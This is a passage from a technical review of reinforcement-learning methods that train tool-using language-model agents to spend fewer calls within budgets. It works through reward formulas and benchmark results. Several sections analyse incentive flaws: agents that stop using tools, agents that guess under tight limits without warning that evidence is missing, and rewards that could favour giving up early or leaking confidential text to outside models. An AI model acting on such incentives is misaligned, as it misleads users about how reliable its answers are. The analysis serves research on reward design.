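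The second kind also occurs outside GAIA. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents to help simulated users, reports that one small model trained with plain GRPO exactly repeated a tool call in about 70% of its training dialogues.

The 68% probably overstates what an agent could save. The judge works with hindsight, so it can mark a search as removable because the search found nothing, which the agent couldn't have known beforehand. The developers checked the judge against a simple rule that catches near-identical calls, and the judge marked 99.8% of the calls the rule caught as removable. But the rule covers only the easiest cases, about a sixth of the calls in that check. The error rates in the table also don't show that waste causes wrong answers, since a hard task can lead to both wasted calls and wrong answers.

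### A budget fixed before training

CARE-PO (Controllable Anchored Relative Efficiency Policy Optimization) gives each training task a reference budget, which is an estimate of how many tool calls the task needs.

1. They took successful attempts with at least five calls, about 64,000 in all, from a public collection called MiroVerse.
2. A language model reduced each attempt to the shortest chain of steps that still supported the answer. The number of steps became the budget, and the facts that the agent had to look up along the way became an evidence checklist.
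3. A second prompt started from the presumption that the budget was too low and looked for missing steps.
4. The developers kept a task only if its checklist had at least two items, its budget was at least as long as the checklist, and the original attempt had used at least twice the budget.

Training used 300 of the 1,825 tasks that passed, with budgets of 3 to 5 calls. The original attempts at these tasks had taken 7 to 12 calls.

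OTC-PO's minimum number of calls and *AdaTIR*'s measure of difficulty both come from the agent's own attempts, so they can change as the agent learns. CARE-PO fixes its budget in advance. *Synthesize and Reward* does too, but its budgets are looser. A task that needs four calls gets a budget of six, and only calls beyond the sixth are penalized. In CARE-PO, every call counts toward the penalty, including those within the budget.

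The budget can still be wrong, because a language model estimated it from a single attempt. Whether it is too high or too low, making fewer calls still increases the reward, other things being equal. The error changes only the size of the increase.

### The reward, worked through

A CARE-PO rollout earns the product of two factors, one for the result and one for economy:

$$R = \big[\,c + (1-c)\,b\,\text{Cov}\,\big]\cdot\big[\,1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\,\big].$$

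Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\text{Cov}$ is the share of the evidence checklist that the agent found. A wrong answer therefore earns a small partial credit, set by $b$, for the evidence behind it. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so the economy factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. It depends on the cost

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{exact repeats}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - \text{Cov}).$$

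A repeated call counts twice, and missing evidence counts as if the agent had spent budget on it.

The user chooses low or high effort with a tag in the prompt. Low effort comes with the advice "Prefer fewer tool calls; stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient", while high effort permits extra calls that are likely to help. During training, the setting also changes the reward. The steepness $\gamma$ is 1.5 at low effort and about 0.67 at high effort. These values reproduce the largest gap between the two curves printed in the paper, which is 0.17. The partial credit $b$ is about 0.13 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort.

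These are the rewards for a task with a budget of four calls. The agent finds all the evidence except in the rows without a call.

| Attempt | Cost $u$ | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 calls | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Right, 4 calls | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, 4 calls, one a repeat | 1.25 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Right, 8 calls | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Right, no call | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
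| Wrong, 4 calls | 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, no call | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two settings give the same reward when usage equals the budget. The low-effort setting gives a larger bonus for staying under the budget and a larger penalty for exceeding it. With these values of $b$, a wrong answer receives at most 0.45 and a right answer at least 0.5, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one, however much of the budget it saves.

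The price of a call depends on the task and on how many calls the agent has already made. At low effort, the first call over a budget of four lowers the reward by 0.18, while the first call over a budget of ten would lower it by 0.07. The ninth call on the four-call task lowers it by only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat by then. The reward therefore discourages an extra call most when the agent is near its budget, and hardly at all when it has already made twice as many calls as it needed.

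### A right answer from memory

OTC-PO and the economy score that Yan and colleagues gave Metis both rank a right answer with no calls above one with two calls. CARE-PO reverses this order. An agent that makes no calls finds none of the evidence, and the penalty for that is exactly one budget, so its right answer earns 1, with no bonus for making few calls. The same answer after two productive calls earns 1.32 at low effort.

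Whether OTC-PO or CARE-PO is better depends on how reliable the model's memory is and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the model remembers the right answer 70% of the time and two searches raise that to 90%. Under OTC-PO, answering from memory scores 0.70 on average and searching scores 0.64 (0.90 × 0.71), so training favours memory. Under CARE-PO at low effort, the averages are 0.70 and about 1.20, so training strongly favours searching. At 3 cents a search, the two searches cost 6 cents and add 20 percentage points of accuracy, which is worth paying for if a right answer is worth more than 30 cents. Searching is therefore the better choice for a question about drug doses, which OTC-PO would train the model to answer from memory, but not for pub trivia, where CARE-PO would train it to search.

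Lucky guesses also do less harm under CARE-PO's order. A lucky guess earns a reward of 1 and leaves the budget unchanged, whereas under OTC-PO it permanently lowers the minimum. If the model's memory and the reference answer are both out of date, CARE-PO still gives the agent an incentive to look up the answer.

This caution leads to needless searching when the agent's memory is reliable. Under CARE-PO, an agent that is always right without tools still gets a higher reward for making two calls to confirm what it knows. OTC-PO and Metis have a better rule for such questions. CARE-PO's training mostly avoids the problem because every task comes from a long attempt with at least two facts to look up.

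### Results on GAIA

The developers trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 for 500 updates each, with tools for searching the web, reading pages, running Python and opening files, and a limit of 20 calls. They trained the OTC-PO agents themselves, from the same starting models and with the same tools. The table gives the percentage of GAIA's 165 validation questions that each agent got right, then the average number of calls per question, over three runs.

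| Size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5 / 8.27 | 28.1 / 4.14 | 31.9 / 5.01 | 31.9 / 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 40.2 / 8.26 | 40.6 / 5.01 | 39.8 / 3.42 | 43.8 / 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 51.3 / 10.66 | 52.1 / 5.57 | 57.4 / 5.20 | 54.7 / 6.12 |

At 9 billion parameters, low effort cut calls by 59% and left accuracy about the same. High effort raised accuracy by 4 points and used one more call per question. At 3 cents a call, each extra right answer costs about 77 cents. High effort didn't improve accuracy at the other two sizes. The 4-billion-parameter agent made 2.6 more calls for the same accuracy, and the 27-billion-parameter agent made more calls and did worse. The effort setting reliably changes how much the agent spends on calls, but high effort does not always improve accuracy.

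The agents didn't compensate for making fewer calls by reasoning longer. At 9 billion parameters and low effort, the agent wrote 45% less text. The total text it processed fell by 67%, from about 104,000 tokens per question to 35,000, because fewer results accumulated in the context.

More than half of the saving came from reducing the share of attempts that hit the 20-call limit from 15.6% to 1.4%. Nearly all such attempts ended in a wrong answer. The price per call may not have caused this drop, because the reward is almost flat that far above the budget, and training an agent only to answer correctly would also discourage these attempts. The developers didn't train such an agent on the same tasks, so their results don't separate the effect of the price from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. The results also don't establish that the fixed budget explains CARE-PO's lead over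 OTC-PO, because OTC-PO also lacks the partial credit for evidence and the successful example that CARE-PO adds to each group.

The agent dropped some calls it needed. According to the judge, 58% of the calls that disappeared at low effort were repeats, 20% had returned nothing new, and 21% were necessary, or about one per question. Still, calls fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the agent answered correctly in every run before and after training, so the saving doesn't come only from giving up on hard questions.

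### Stating a budget in the prompt

CARE-PO's developers also tested telling the model in its prompt how many calls it could make, instead of training it. With this budget, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls (8.50 instead of 8.26) and its accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. All the agents in the comparison already had instructions to use tools economically, so the result measures the effect of adding a number to such an instruction.

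The effort tags worked a little better on the untrained model. The low tag cut calls to 7.01 but lost 3.2 points, and the high tag gave 40.6% with 7.77 calls. After training, the low tag saved nearly four times as many calls and lost 0.4 points. A model can make fewer calls when prompted to, but it doesn't learn from the prompt which calls are useless.

The tags alone don't explain the trained agent's two settings either. In another run the developers kept the tags and gave both settings the same price:

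| 9-billion-parameter agent | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Different prices (CARE-PO) | 39.8 / 3.42 | 43.8 / 4.44 |
| Same price, tags only | 39.2 / 4.07 | 40.6 / 4.91 |

With a single penalty per call, the high tag still produced more calls, but the accuracy gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.4. The 3.2-point difference at high effort is in the direction the design predicts, but it is weak evidence because it amounts to about five questions.

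### Accuracy lost on shorter questions

The developers also tested the agents on four sets of questions that mostly need two facts. The 9-billion-parameter agent lost accuracy on all four at both effort settings. On 2Wiki it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort, while OTC-PO scored 70.6%. On Bamboogle at low effort, the agent averaged half a call per question and got about 43% right, by the paper's combined score for accuracy and calls, while the untrained model got more than 60%.

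The agent averaged half a call per question, so it made no call on at least half of the questions. It did this even though CARE-PO gives no thrift bonus for answers made without a call. Every training task came from an attempt in which at least half of the calls were surplus, so making far fewer calls was nearly always right in training, but a two-step question has few surplus calls to remove.

At low effort, only the 9-billion-parameter agent lost a significant amount of accuracy on these four sets. It also reduced its calls the most, making 23% as many as its untrained version, compared with 35% for the 27-billion-parameter agent and 48% for the smallest. On 2Wiki, the 27-billion-parameter agent got about 81% right with 2.44 calls, against about 80% with 6.78 before training. OTC-PO at that size made only a third of a call fewer, 2.11, but scored 66.8%.

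### When an agent stops calling tools

The OTC-PO agent in that comparison is a copy saved partway through training. After about 300 updates, the 27-billion-parameter agent's calls fell to one per hundred rollouts, a failure called call-count collapse. In a longer run of 1,000 updates, the agent again stopped making calls, and its success rate in training also fell. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter OTC-PO agents didn't collapse.

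The reward and the algorithm can together cause a collapse. First the agent answers a few easy tasks without a call, earns the top score and becomes less inclined to call in general. It then guesses on harder tasks, and soon every rollout in a group is wrong. This leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, a failure known as advantage collapse (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), so the tasks that most need tools no longer train the agent to use them. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that a strong penalty early in training risks this, because the agent may learn to avoid tools before it learns where they help.

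This drift can occur even without a price on calls. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that an image agent trained with plain GRPO used tools in only about 20% to 35% of its rollouts. The update tended to discourage tool calls in groups with mixed results and had no effect in groups where every rollout failed. The paper's method returns to a point where the agent turned to a tool and samples several new continuations from there, which gives the agent more chances to use the tool successfully.

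CARE-PO adds the successful attempt from which it derived the budget to the agent's eight rollouts, making a group of nine. Suppose all eight rollouts guess wrongly without calling a tool, while the source attempt took ten calls on a budget of four and earns 0.55. Every advantage would be zero if the group contained only the eight rollouts. Adding the source attempt gives each wrong guess an advantage of about −0.35 and the source attempt +2.83, so the update discourages guessing and makes the source attempt's calls more likely. When the agent is doing well, the wasteful source attempt scores below the group's average, and the program sets its negative advantage to zero.

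The ninth member doesn't protect tool use in every case. If all eight rollouts are right from memory, each earns 1 and the source attempt lowers the average, so every answer without a call gets an advantage of +0.35. The update then reinforces answering from memory, which is reasonable if the agent knows the answer but harmful if it guessed correctly by luck.

In the long training run at 27 billion parameters, CARE-PO settled at about three calls per rollout, and fewer than 1% of rollouts made none. But the developers never trained a version without the source attempt, so it's unclear whether the source attempt prevented the collapse. They did remove the penalty for missing evidence in the 9-billion-parameter agent, and calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00, even though a right answer with no call would then earn 1.45 at low effort, the highest reward available. All of the increase came in attempts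 that ended in wrong answers. At that size, at least, the penalty does more to make the agent give up a failing search than to keep it from calling too little.

OTC-PO's collapse at 27 billion parameters may be due to the training settings as well as the model's size. For both methods at that size, the developers used a learning rate two thirds higher than for the smaller models and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In their own experiments with smaller models, Wang and colleagues found that OTC-PO delayed the early collapse of GRPO training.

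As with Su and colleagues' chart-reading agent, a falling call count could mean that the agent is skipping unnecessary calls or that it is giving up on tools. A better sign is whether it still makes more calls on tasks that need more. Late in training, the 27-billion-parameter CARE-PO agent averaged 2.57 calls in successful rollouts on tasks with a budget of three, and 3.54 on tasks with a budget of five. Early in training, its calls did not increase with the budget.

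Developers also need to read the rollouts, because formatting errors can stop an agent from making working tool calls, and changing the price per call would not fix that. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes agents that increasingly confused the markers around a tool call, until they opened a call and ended their turn without writing a request. They still had much of their skill with tools, which reappeared when the prompt used a different format.

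## Two agents trained to keep to a budget given with the task

A user can ask CARE-PO for low or high effort but can't tell it to make at most four searches. Two projects from autumn 2026 train agents to follow a numerical limit that can change from task to task.

### A price and a limit

A penalty on each call discourages every call, while a limit lets the agent make calls without penalty until they run out. The earlier question about the novelist's home town, where two searches together raise the chance of being right from 5% to 85%, shows the difference. Suppose the agent first wastes a search on the novelist's date of birth.

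With a penalty of 0.15 per search, the two useful searches are still worth making, and the wasted search lowers the agent's average from 0.55 to 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. Under a limit of two searches, the agent can find the town but has no search left to look up the population, which it needs for the answer. Its average score therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.05.

The opposite happens when the agent has a search to spare. Suppose one remaining search would raise its chance of success from 85% to 90%. A penalty of 0.15 per search would make the agent stop, but under a limit it should search, because using the spare search doesn't reduce its reward. When the limit is tight, the agent therefore has to be more selective about its early calls than its last.

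A price can be equivalent to a budget that is averaged over many tasks. *CLAUSE* (2025) shows that, under standard conditions, the price that keeps an agent to an average budget equals the accuracy it would gain from one more unit of that budget. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for choosing which experiments to run. But an agent with an average budget of three searches per question can make six on one question and none on the next, so an average budget doesn't enforce a limit of three on each question.

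Stating the limit in the prompt is not enough. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models a spending limit and told them the cost after every call. Strong models still often exceeded the limit, and more advanced reasoning models kept to it only by becoming too cautious.

### AnySearch, trained with a display and then without it

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained a search agent called AnySearch on the same Wikipedia copy and question sets as Search-R1. Each question came with a limit of one to five searches. Once the agent reached the limit, it could still reason but had to answer without more searches.

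The first phase lasts 100 GRPO updates. The search limit starts at five and falls by one every 20 updates. Before each step, the program displays how many searches the agent has used and how many remain. The agent is also instructed to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile.

For the remaining 400 updates, Sun and colleagues removed the display and those extra instructions, so the agent saw only the total, once, at the start. They also gave the agent more attempts at the limits where it was doing worst. A limit of one soon came up in nearly 30% of attempts, and a limit of five in about 12%. The agent now had to ration its searches itself, but it could still count its earlier queries in the text.

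The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{length}} + 0.3\,a\,E.$$

The first two scores are 1 or 0, and the length score is negative for very long outputs and otherwise 0. The factor $a$ is the share of the group's answers that are right. The economy score $E$ is 0 for a wrong answer. For a right one, it is the share of the budget left over, multiplied by a rank that runs from 1 for the right answer with the fewest searches to 0 for the one with the most. Here is a group with a limit of five and no formatting errors:

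| Answer | Searches | Budget left | Rank | Economy score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| right | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| right | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| wrong | 2 | 0.6 | – | 0 | 0.15 |
| wrong | 5 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.15 |

AnySearch therefore penalizes each search as well as limiting the number of searches, and the penalty grows as the limit tightens because each search uses a larger share of the budget. At a limit of one, the agent loses the whole economy score by using its only search. If 60% of the group is right and the agent has a 50% chance of success without searching, the search increases its expected reward only if it raises that chance above 68%. With a limit but no penalty, any improvement would justify the search.

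### Accuracy rises with the limit, but searching does not

With 7 billion parameters and a limit of five, AnySearch averaged 43.1% exact matches over seven question sets. Search-R1 averaged 39.7%, and an untrained agent with a display of its remaining budget averaged 22.7%. The next table gives accuracy and searches per question at three limits. (The searches come from dividing accuracy by the tool productivity that Sun and colleagues report.)

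| Question set | AnySearch, limit 4 | AnySearch, limit 5 | AnySearch, limit 6 | Search-R1, limit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.6 / 1.27 | 39.5 / 1.17 | 39.8 / 1.12 | 37.5 / 1.77 |
| 2Wiki | 35.1 / 1.25 | 36.4 / 1.21 | 37.2 / 1.17 | 36.2 / 1.66 |
| Musique | 19.2 / 1.25 | 20.5 / 1.20 | 21.2 / 1.18 | 17.4 / 1.38 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4 / 1.20 | 39.8 / 1.22 | 40.8 / 1.20 | 37.6 / 1.78 |

Accuracy kept rising at limits of six to eight searches, which the agent never had in training. The agent makes about 1.2 searches per question at all three limits, and on three of the four sets it makes slightly fewer as the limit rises. These averages don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that it learned to search in proportion to its budget. In one of their examples, it uses four of its six searches to find out when the French reached Saint Martin, but such cases must be rare.

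The agent averages 1.2 searches per question, so a limit of four seldom restricts it, and tighter limits better test how well it rations searches. On Bamboogle with a limit of three, AnySearch scored about 38% and Search-R1 about 34%, a difference of roughly five questions in 125.

The economy score seems to have an effect. When Sun and colleagues removed it from a 4-billion-parameter version, searches on 2Wiki rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 per question, and accuracy fell from 37.5% to 34.8%. The full version got 417 questions right that the version without it got wrong, and the reverse happened on 77.

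They also varied the display and tested each version on HotpotQA at several limits. An agent that never had the display or the extra instructions did worst of the trained versions. An agent trained with both but tested without them also did worse than AnySearch, especially at tight limits. Restoring them to AnySearch after training made almost no difference, which suggests it no longer needs them.

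However, Sun and colleagues didn't test an agent that had the display throughout training and kept it afterwards. The agent trained with a permanent display may have done poorly only because the display was suddenly removed. A line of text at each step takes very little compute, so a developer could leave it in place.

### Ten ways to penalize overspending

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, do keep the display. They also let the agent exceed its budget in nearly all their training runs, so it can learn from the consequences.

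Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent does digital chores by writing programs that call apps such as Spotify and Venmo. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid and handles objects, guided by text descriptions. An AppWorld budget limits steps (turns of the model), calls to the apps, or tokens, while a BabyAI budget limits turns. They trained a separate agent for each kind of budget, using six budget sizes for each kind. The larger model's step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

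They compared ten rewards, which pay the following for right and wrong results:

| Reward | Right, half the budget | Right, full budget | Right, 1.5 times the budget | Wrong, 1.5 times the budget | Average gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
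| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | 1 | 1 | stopped | stopped | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

The last column gives each reward's average distance from the best of the ten at each budget, over eight experiments, in success within budget (the share of tasks the agent completes without exceeding the budget). Dual and Rate have a range because part of their penalty changes during training. That part rises while the agent exceeds a given budget in more than 5% of attempts and falls otherwise. Dual adds a penalty that grows with the amount by which the agent exceeds the budget.

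Gate is the simplest rule, since it rewards only success within the budget, and it came second. Trunc rewards the same successes but stops each attempt at the limit, and it did much worse. Under Gate, an attempt that runs over still finishes but scores 0. If another attempt in the group succeeds within the budget, the update discourages everything the agent wrote in the over-budget attempt, including what came after the limit. If every attempt runs over, they all score 0 under Gate and the agent learns nothing, while Dual can still favour the attempts that went over by less.

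The ranking of the top agents is uncertain because Lamb and colleagues trained most agents only once. When they trained Linear-Mag three times, its results differed by about 10 points at medium budgets.

### Success within budget and compliance

Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps, and the smaller model completed 19%. The larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Training on task success alone helped, but that agent still often exceeded its budget and used about the same number of tokens whatever the budget was. It was given the same budget display as the other agents, so the display doesn't limit token use without a penalty.

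The better budget rewards improved both success within budget and compliance, the share of attempts that end within budget whether or not they succeed. An agent could comply perfectly by giving up at once, so compliance means little by itself. No reward produced perfect compliance. Gate-Neg generally came closest, but agents trained with it completed fewer tasks within budget than those trained with Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's heavy penalty made the agent hesitant near the limit.

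The gains extended to budgets outside the training range. The larger model trained on budgets of 10 to 29 steps, and Lamb and colleagues tested it on 4 to 36. They also tested call budgets outside the trained range, but token budgets only within it. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model kept completing more tasks as its budget rose past 29 steps. Without retraining, the agents also kept most of their advantage on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts.

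Step and token use generally rose with the stated budget. The number of calls rose sharply with a task's difficulty but changed little with the budget, much as the number of AnySearch's searches did. An agent can save tokens by writing less and steps by combining calls, but it can't leave out a call the task requires.

### Does putting more calls into each step save anything?

Under a step budget, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step. The prompt advised all of them to combine independent calls, and the penalty for exceeding the budget apparently taught the agents trained with it to follow that advice.

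A step budget doesn't count calls, so an agent could save a step by making several speculative calls at once. Lamb and colleagues don't give the total number of calls under step budgets, so it's unclear whether their agents did this. In their instructions for call budgets, they point out that combining calls saves nothing.

Steps do cost money themselves, because the agent rereads the existing text at every turn. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that this rereading accounts for up to 73% of the cost of long sessions. At the price they list for Claude Opus 5.5, reading a stored text of 100,000 tokens costs 2.2 cents. Rereading for three independent searches costs 6.6 cents if the agent makes them one at a time, and 2.2 cents if it makes them together. Making them together saves 4.4 cents, more than the 3 cents in search fees.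 With only 10,000 tokens of text, it saves 0.44 cents, and one unnecessary one-cent search would cancel that saving.

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, measured the whole bill on 100 hard web-research questions from a test called BrowseComp. They told GPT-5, which they had not trained for this, to make either one call or at least three in each step:

| | One call per step | Three calls per step |
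|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |
| Steps per question | 45.7 | 23.8 |
| Cost of 100 questions, with tool fees | $102.50 | $65.70 |
| Average time per question | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |

Total calls per question must have risen from about 45 to about 70, yet cost fell by 36% and time by 41%. Similarly, *E-Bench* (2026) reports that models that make fewer calls per turn tend to use more tokens per task.

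Combining calls can therefore save resources, at least on long tasks where each call uses few of them. When the extra calls are resource-intensive or unnecessary, combining them instead shifts use to a resource the budget doesn't count. The agent also acts with less information. A BabyAI agent that sends seven moves together can't look around between them, and one unrecognized move cancels them all. A budget that covered steps, calls and tokens together would remove the incentive to shift use from one to another, but Lamb and colleagues leave this to future work.

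There is little sign that AnySearch replaced searches with longer reasoning. On 2Wiki, its 8-billion-parameter Llama version wrote about 430 tokens per question, excluding search results, compared with about 690 for Search-R1.

### When the budget is too small for the task

Suppose a question needs two searches and the user allows one. AnySearch can't exceed that limit, so it has to answer with what it has found. In training, it receives the same 0.15 reward for a well-formatted wrong answer as for "I don't know", so guessing doesn't lower its reward and sometimes raises it. It also gets a lot of practice guessing, because many training attempts at HotpotQA questions allow only one search. A user who sets a tight limit is therefore likely to get an answer with no warning that the agent lacked the evidence for it.

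Lamb and colleagues' agents can exceed their budget, and the reward determines when doing so is worthwhile. Suppose an agent would need 1.5 times the budget to finish a task, but could stop early and fail, for a reward of about 0. Under Gate-Neg, it should always stop. Under Gate, both choices earn nothing. Under Sigmoid-Gate, the expected reward for continuing is the chance of success minus 0.46, so continuing is better when that chance is above 46%. Under Dual, the threshold is between 25% and 75%.

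In BabyAI, the agents generally overspent by the largest share of the budget when the budget was tightest. Lamb and colleagues accept that a strict limit still needs an outside cutoff. For an agent that acts on real accounts, a cutoff could leave a task half done, with only some payments sent.

Their rewards also give the agent nothing for reporting that the budget is too small. To report this, the agent would have to recognize the problem in time, which current models do badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed completed attempts to five models and asked at each turn how much more budget the task needed, or whether it was impossible. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time when 60% of the budget had been used. Even so, stopping each attempt the first time a model answered "impossible" would have saved 28%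 to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Training can improve this judgment. In a box-pushing puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it was trained to imitate correct predictions. When reinforcement learning was used without this first stage, the model either called everything impossible or produced invalid output.

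Ordinary reinforcement learning for search seems to make the problem worse. *BAPO* (2026) found that it raised accuracy on complex questions but weakened agents' awareness of their limits, and that the trained agents almost never said "I don't know". To correct this, *BAPO* rewards that answer only when the question appears to be beyond the agent's ability. With a changing budget, a developer would have to judge this separately for each budget, since a question beyond the agent with one search may be easy with three.

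## ToolOrchestra, a small model that hires larger ones

Under a limit of four calls, every call counts the same. That is reasonable for searches that cost a cent each, but when the tools include other language models, one call can cost many times as much as another and take minutes to return. The agent then has to decide whether to call a model and which one to call.

The earlier rule for a single call also applies to this choice. Suppose a small model answers correctly 60% of the time for 1 cent, and a large one 80% of the time for 8 cents. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, the average profit is 11 cents with the small model and 8 with the large one, so the agent should call the small model. If a right answer is worth 50 cents, the profits are 29 and 32 cents, so it should call the large one. The two models are equally profitable when a right answer is worth 35 cents.

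Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained an orchestrator, a model whose main job is to choose which tools and other models to call, in *ToolOrchestra* (November 2025). Their agent, Orchestrator-8B, starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

In the main tests, the agent can search the web, search a local collection of documents and run Python. It can also call seven other models: one that specializes in code, two in mathematics, and four general ones, including GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Each tool or model appears to the agent as a name, a description and a list of parameters. To describe each model, Su and colleagues had it attempt ten training tasks, then asked another model to summarize its strengths and weaknesses. Qwen3-32B, for example, is described as strong in biology and weak in exact chemical names. The agent has up to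 50 turns for each task.

### Tasks, prices and preferences in training

Training needs tasks that a program can check, and few existed for this kind of work, so Su and colleagues had language models invent them. For each of ten fields, such as travel or medicine, a model created a database and functions for changing it. It then wrote user requests, each with a list of the correct function calls. In one example, the agent has to cancel a customer's cinema ticket and refund it in full. Another model made the requests harder by adding constraints.

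Su and colleagues discarded a task if its reference calls caused an error, if models failed it in all eight attempts, or if a model could solve it without acting. The agent solves a task if it leaves the database in the right state, changes the right entries and tells the user what they need to know. The collection has 4,063 tasks, but NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports that Orchestrator-8B was trained on only 552 synthetic problems, with 1,296 prompts in all. The training also used an existing collection of general reasoning questions.

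Each training example offers a random subset of the tools, so the agent can't rely on GPT-5 always being available. Prices also vary, and come from the price lists of ten companies that host models. With only one price list, the agent could learn to call Qwen3-32B out of habit. Varying the prices gives it a reason to take them into account.

Some prompts also include a user's preferences. In one, a company employee has confidential information on a server with plenty of computing power and wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. Each of these prompts is paired with a list of weights between 0 and 1, one for each tool and one each for accuracy, money and time. In this example, the weights are 1 for local search and the two open models that the company could run itself, and 0 for everything else. The training program uses the weights to compute the reward, but the agent sees only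 the prompt.

### Turning cents and minutes into a reward

For each attempt, the program records whether it succeeded, what it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. These quantities have different units, so the program rescales each one across the attempts at the same task, setting the best value to 1 and the worst to 0. It then multiplies the rescaled values by the user's weights and adds them up. A failed attempt scores 0, however cheap or fast it was.

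Take three attempts by an agent whose user gives accuracy a weight of 1, money and time 0.5 each, and has no favourite tools:

| Attempt | Cents | Minutes | Money score | Time score | Total if failures kept their savings | Actual reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap success | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | +1.18 |
| Costly success | 22 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.09 |
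| Failure | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.27 |

The cheap success gets a money score of (22 − 6) / (22 − 2) = 0.8. If failed runs also got credit for saving money and time, giving up after two minutes would earn as much reward as the costly success, and twice as much with full weights on money and time. Setting the reward for failures to 0 removes this incentive, much as OTC-PO does by multiplying its efficiency score by correctness.

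However, the rescaling discards the actual amounts of money. If the two successes had cost 6.0 and 6.1 cents and the failure 6.1, the cheaper success would get a money score of 1 and the other 0, so saving a tenth of a cent would be worth half as much as being right. Conversely, one runaway attempt costing 2 dollars would give 6 cents and 22 cents nearly the same score. With an ordinary penalty, GRPO exaggerates tiny savings mainly in groups with nearly uniform results, but the rescaling can do so in any group. A user can tell the agent that money matters, but can't set a weight that values a right answer at 20 cents.

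The reward also handles tool preferences badly, because it counts calls. Suppose the confidential task has two attempts, both successful. The first makes one local search and earns 0. The second makes four local searches, also sends the confidential text to o3, a model that OpenAI hosts, and earns 1. Weights can't be negative, so the reward can favour the tools a user wants but can't penalize the ones a user wants to avoid. A weight on money would discourage the extra searches, but this example has none.

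### Results

Su and colleagues used three tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields, of which they used only those without images. FRAMES has 824 questions that each need facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for telecom, retail and airline companies. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Cost and time are averages per task over HLE and FRAMES. "Basic" tools are search, code and the functions a task provides.

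| Agent | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | basic and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | basic and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
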